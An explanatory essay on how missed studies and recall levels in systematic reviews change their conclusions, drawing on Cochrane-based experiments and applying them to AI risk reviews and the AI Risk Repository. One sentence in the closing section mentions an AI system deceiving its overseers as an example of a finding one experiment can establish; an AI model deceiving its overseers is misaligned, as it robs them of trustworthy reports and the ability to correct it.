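Recall counts every missed study equally, even though some studies affect a review's conclusions more than others. Missing one small trial out of 30 may barely change a pooled estimate, while missing the only study of a rare side effect leaves the review with nothing to report about that effect. A review with 70% recall can therefore reach the same conclusions as a complete one, and even 95% recall doesn't rule out an important error.

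### Removing studies at random

Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, tested how missing studies affect 824 numerical results from 32 Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions. They removed publications from each review at random, recalculated every result and averaged the counts over 20 repetitions.

| Publications removed from each review | Average recall | Results that changed or disappeared | Results that disappeared |
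|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 38 (5%) | 7 |
| 5 | 63% | 200 (24%) | 80 |
| 10 | 45% | 328 (40%) | 148 |
| 20 | 28% | 483 (59%) | 294 |

A result disappeared when all of its studies were removed. This happened often because about half of the results came from only one or two studies. Kusa's team counted each disappearance as an error of 100%. With five publications removed, the average error was 10.0%. The 80 results that disappeared account for 9.7 percentage points of that, so most of the error came from questions that the reduced review could no longer answer. The remaining results changed little on average.

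The experiment may understate the effect of losing a whole study, because a study described in several publications stayed in the calculation as long as one of them did.

### Shorter searches

Some kinds of study are harder to find than others, so real searches do not miss studies at random. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) tested 14 shorter versions of the searches used in 60 Cochrane reviews. The shorter versions covered one, two or three medical databases, with or without a check of reference lists. The reviews' original authors then judged whether the smaller set of studies would change their conclusions.

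Searching only one database, Embase, changed 27% of the conclusions (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Searching three databases and the reference lists changed 8% (3% to 18%). These figures include conclusions that stayed the same but became less certain. Opposite conclusions were much rarer, at about 2% when the search combined two databases, or one database with reference lists. The authors judged their own published conclusions, which may have made them reluctant to report a change.

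A companion study, *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020), avoided that problem by comparing only the numbers. It recalculated one pooled result from each of 47 of the reviews. Depending on the search, 34% to 79% of the results were identical to the originals, and 6% to 13% either changed direction or disappeared. None of the reversed results was statistically significant. The shorter searches did not consistently make treatments look better or worse.

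However, one pooled estimate, for patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, was wrong by a factor of up to 2.4. None of the shorter searches could find two of its five trials, which were unpublished and came from the company that sponsored the research. Those two trials carried 82.5% of the statistical weight, so a search that found the other three had 60% recall but captured only 17.5% of the weight. AI risk reviews face a similar danger when a developer runs the largest test of its own model but does not publish it.

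*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger sample of 2,512 Cochrane reviews. It removed every study missing from PubMed, a free medical database, which left 89%. The main result changed by at least 5% in 19% of the reviews and by at least 20% in about 10%. Both figures include 98 reviews that lost all their usable data.

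### Why the number of studies matters

Results can also be stable at much lower recall. In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) simulated ranked screening in 48 Cochrane reviews of medical tests. Each time the ranking reached another relevant study, they recalculated the pooled sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears).

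Stopping early gave an average recall of 70% for the studies behind each review's main result. The average error in that result was 1.3 percentage points, less than the roughly two points the team expected from recalculating a published result with all its studies.

The main reason is that each new study has less influence when the review already includes many. The table shows the largest change in an estimate caused by adding the last study found.

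| Studies in the pooled result | Largest change from the last study |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 16 percentage points |
| 10 or more | 4 points |
| 20 or more | 2 points |
| 50 or more | 1 point |

An estimate from 20 of 40 studies can therefore be more reliable than one from every study when only five exist. Estimates from three studies were accurate only to within about 50% of their final values.

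This helps explain why Marshall's team found larger changes at higher recall. The team's pooled results combined a median of four studies, while Norman's 1.3-point error comes from the largest pooled result in each review. The two studies also measured change on different scales. Even in Norman's data, individual results could be wrong by much more than the average, by as much as eight points under a cautious stopping rule.

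Many questions about AI have too few comparable studies for this kind of stability. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) presents an AI system that carries out meta-analyses, and compares its work with a human meta-analysis of how well language models persuade people. The system recovered five of the seven studies in the human version, a recall of 71%. Its search missed one study, and it could not download the full text of another. A recall of 71% is much less reassuring with seven studies than with 40.

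### Stopping when the answer is clear

If the number of studies found matters more than the share, a team could stop screening once it has enough evidence for a decision, instead of aiming for a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson tested two such rules in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. They assumed that someone has set a threshold for whether a medical test is good enough. The software ranks the records, and each relevant study updates the pooled estimate.

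Under the first rule, the confidence boundary, screening stops when the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. If the threshold for sensitivity is 75%, an estimate of 84% with an interval from 78% to 90% would end the screening, but an interval from 72% to 90% would not.

The second rule, harmonic shrinkage, ignores the confidence interval. It requires every estimate so far to be on the same side of the threshold and outside a margin that narrows as studies accumulate. After *i* studies, the upper edge of the margin is:

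threshold + *s* × (1 − threshold) ÷ *i*

Fletcher and Stevenson set *s* to 0.25. With a threshold of 75%, the edge is about 81% after one study and 76% after five, so a single study that estimates the sensitivity at 82% would be enough to stop. If the estimates ever fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule never stops.

The researchers tested the rules on 135 questions from Cochrane reviews, each with at least five usable studies. The thresholds were 75% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The table compares the new rules with one version of the older knee method, which stops when relevant records become scarce.

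| Rule | Measure | Same decision as with all studies | Records left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence boundary | False positives | 97% | 85% | 31% |
| Confidence boundary | Sensitivity | 93% | 74% | 42% |
| Harmonic shrinkage | False positives | 89% | 96% | 18% |
| Harmonic shrinkage | Sensitivity | 81% | 93% | 18% |
| Knee method | False positives | 99% | 75% | 91% |
| Knee method | Sensitivity | 98% | 75% | 91% |

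The confidence boundary usually led to the right decision after finding fewer than half of the relevant studies. But for sensitivity, the knee method left just as many records unread and led to the right decision more often. The confidence boundary's clearest advantage is that it tends to continue screening when the answer is uncertain, which was common. For 42% of the sensitivity questions, even the complete set of studies was not enough to place the test confidently on one side of the threshold.

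A rule that stops on a 95% confidence interval can lead to wrong decisions more than 5% of the time. For sensitivity, the rule stopped early on about 105 of the 135 questions and reached the wrong decision on about 10 of them. One likely reason is that it checks the interval after every new study, and each check is another opportunity to stop on a chance result. Repeated checks in a living review carry the same risk.

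The method also assumes that the estimate's errors roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when there are few studies. Fletcher and Stevenson tested it only on reviews of medical tests. The method could suit a narrow AI question, such as whether a filter blocks at least 90% of harmful requests, if enough studies measured this in the same way. Most AI risk reviews ask several questions, and a team that stopped when one question had a clear answer could miss most of the evidence on the others.

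### Random and skewed losses

Low recall did little harm in Norman's simulations, partly because the studies found early were similar to those found late. Ranked and random screening produced errors of similar size for the same number of studies, so the ranking evidently did not favour studies with unusually good or bad results. Norman's team therefore considers 95% recall sufficient for the main result only if the ranking is unbiased.

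Suppose that 100 studies have tested AI systems for some problem, and that 50 report it. A review finds 75% of the studies that report the problem and 95% of those that do not:

| | Exist | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Report the problem | 50 | 37.5 |
| Do not report it | 50 | 47.5 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The review's recall is 85%, and the problem appears in 37.5 of the 85 studies it found, or 44%. If it had found 85% of the studies with the problem and 85% of those without it, it would have included 42.5 of each, and the share with the problem would have been 50%. Random losses would rarely split exactly evenly between the two groups, but they would usually move the share by only about two percentage points.

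More studies would make random losses matter less but would not correct a skewed loss. With 10,000 studies and the same two recall rates, the share would still be 44%, but its 95% confidence interval would narrow to about 43% to 45%, giving readers good reason to trust a wrong figure.

Overall coverage limits how far a skewed loss can distort a share:

true share = coverage × share among found studies + (1 − coverage) × share among missed studies

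The share among missed studies must be between 0% and 100%, so the range of possible true shares is as wide as the proportion missed. In the example, the true share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 52.5%. With 95% coverage, the range would be only five points wide. With 53%, as in the coverage example at the start, a reported share of 60% could mean a true share from 32% to 79%.

A skewed loss is plausible in AI risk research because some language models give lower scores to papers about failures and risks. A team can check for skew by rereading a sample of rejected records and comparing the relevant studies it finds there with those it had included. In the example, five of every six missed studies report the problem. If the team recovered ten missed studies, about eight would report the problem, and random losses would produce that result only about 5% of the time. This check cannot detect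 a skew in the search itself.

### What different claims can withstand

The medical experiments measured changes in numerical results. *Defining the process to literature searching in systematic reviews* notes, about qualitative and public health research, that it is harder to show how much a missed study mattered when studies do not provide data that a team can pool. Many AI risk reviews have the same difficulty. How many papers they can miss without their conclusions changing depends on what they claim.

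One sound experiment can establish **that something has happened**, such as an AI system deceiving its overseers. Missing ten similar experiments would not change that conclusion. Even a review that finds only 53% of the relevant papers would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of three such experiments, if each were missed independently. It might miss all three if they used the same unfamiliar term. The review could also reach the wrong conclusion by missing a single paper that undermines the result, such as a follow-up showing that it came from a faulty test.

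When a review reports the share of papers that find a risk, missing papers at random usually changes that share little if the review includes many studies. If the missed papers are skewed, the coverage formula limits the error, but the error can still be large compared with a small share. For example, if a review with 95% coverage finds a risk in 2% of papers, the true share could be almost 7%. The share of papers also doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in deployed systems.

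When a review estimates how well a remedy works from 20 or more comparable studies, missing a few at random should hardly matter. Missing one of only three studies could change the conclusion, and so could missing a dominant study from a larger set. Experiments on AI systems often use different models and measures, so a review of 20 may contain only a few that are comparable.

**A claim that nobody has studied a topic** is false if the review missed even one paper on it. At 95% coverage, a review of a field with 1,000 relevant papers misses 50, and any of them could be the only one on its topic. If a topic has just one paper, a review with 53% coverage will wrongly report a gap 47% of the time. In the experiment by Kusa's team, many of the results that disappeared had only one or two studies behind them, which shows how easily this can happen.

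### Two findings from the AI Risk Repository

A couple of missed documents could greatly change one finding in the AI Risk Repository but would barely affect another. Slattery and colleagues found that only two of the repository's 74 documents (2.7%) covered AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems have interests that people should protect. If the team had missed two other documents that covered it, the correct figure would be four of 76 (5.3%), nearly double.

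The team also found that 62% of risks arise after a system is deployed. This share is based on the 1,480 risks that the team had enough information to code by cause and timing, an average of 20 per document. Two more documents would therefore add about 40 risks, which would raise the share to 63% if they all arose after deployment and lower it to 60% if none did. The share would fall to 50% only if the team had missed about 18 documents that contained no post-deployment risks.

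A larger loss could matter more, and the original search and screening found at most 41% of the eligible documents known to have existed then. If the Repository were still missing as many documents as it contains, and those documents placed only 40% of their risks after deployment, the true share of post-deployment risks would be 51%.

Few general frameworks would still discuss AI welfare if the figure were 5.3%. But neither figure shows that few researchers study AI welfare, because the Repository excludes documents about a single category of risk. A paper devoted entirely to AI welfare would not qualify, however easy it was to find. Slattery's team also points out that the Repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, so a small share does not mean a risk is unimportant.

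### When 95% recall is enough

For some purposes, 95% recall is more than a review needs. Norman's team found that stopping at 95% changed the main estimates by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, and that the estimates were often nearly the same at much lower recall. A review that asks whether a well-studied failure occurs at all, or what most papers on a large topic measure, could stop well before 95% without changing its conclusion. Reviewers might make better use of the time saved by searching another database.

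How thorough a search needs to be also depends on who will use the answer. Marshall and colleagues suggest that searching PubMed alone may be acceptable for an urgent review or a broad overview, but recommend a fuller search for national guidelines and drug licensing. They cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, who would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a rapid review. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system might accept only a much lower risk.

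A recall of 95% is too low to support a claim that nobody has studied a topic, and it can be too low for conclusions about a rare risk or estimates based on a handful of studies. Raising recall across the whole review would take a lot of work. The team can instead list the conclusions that one or two more papers could overturn, and run a separate search for each. Before calling AI welfare neglected, for example, it could search for "sentience", "moral status" and "digital minds", read all the results, and ask researchers in that field. If it still found nothing, it should report where and when it looked, and claim only that it found no studies.
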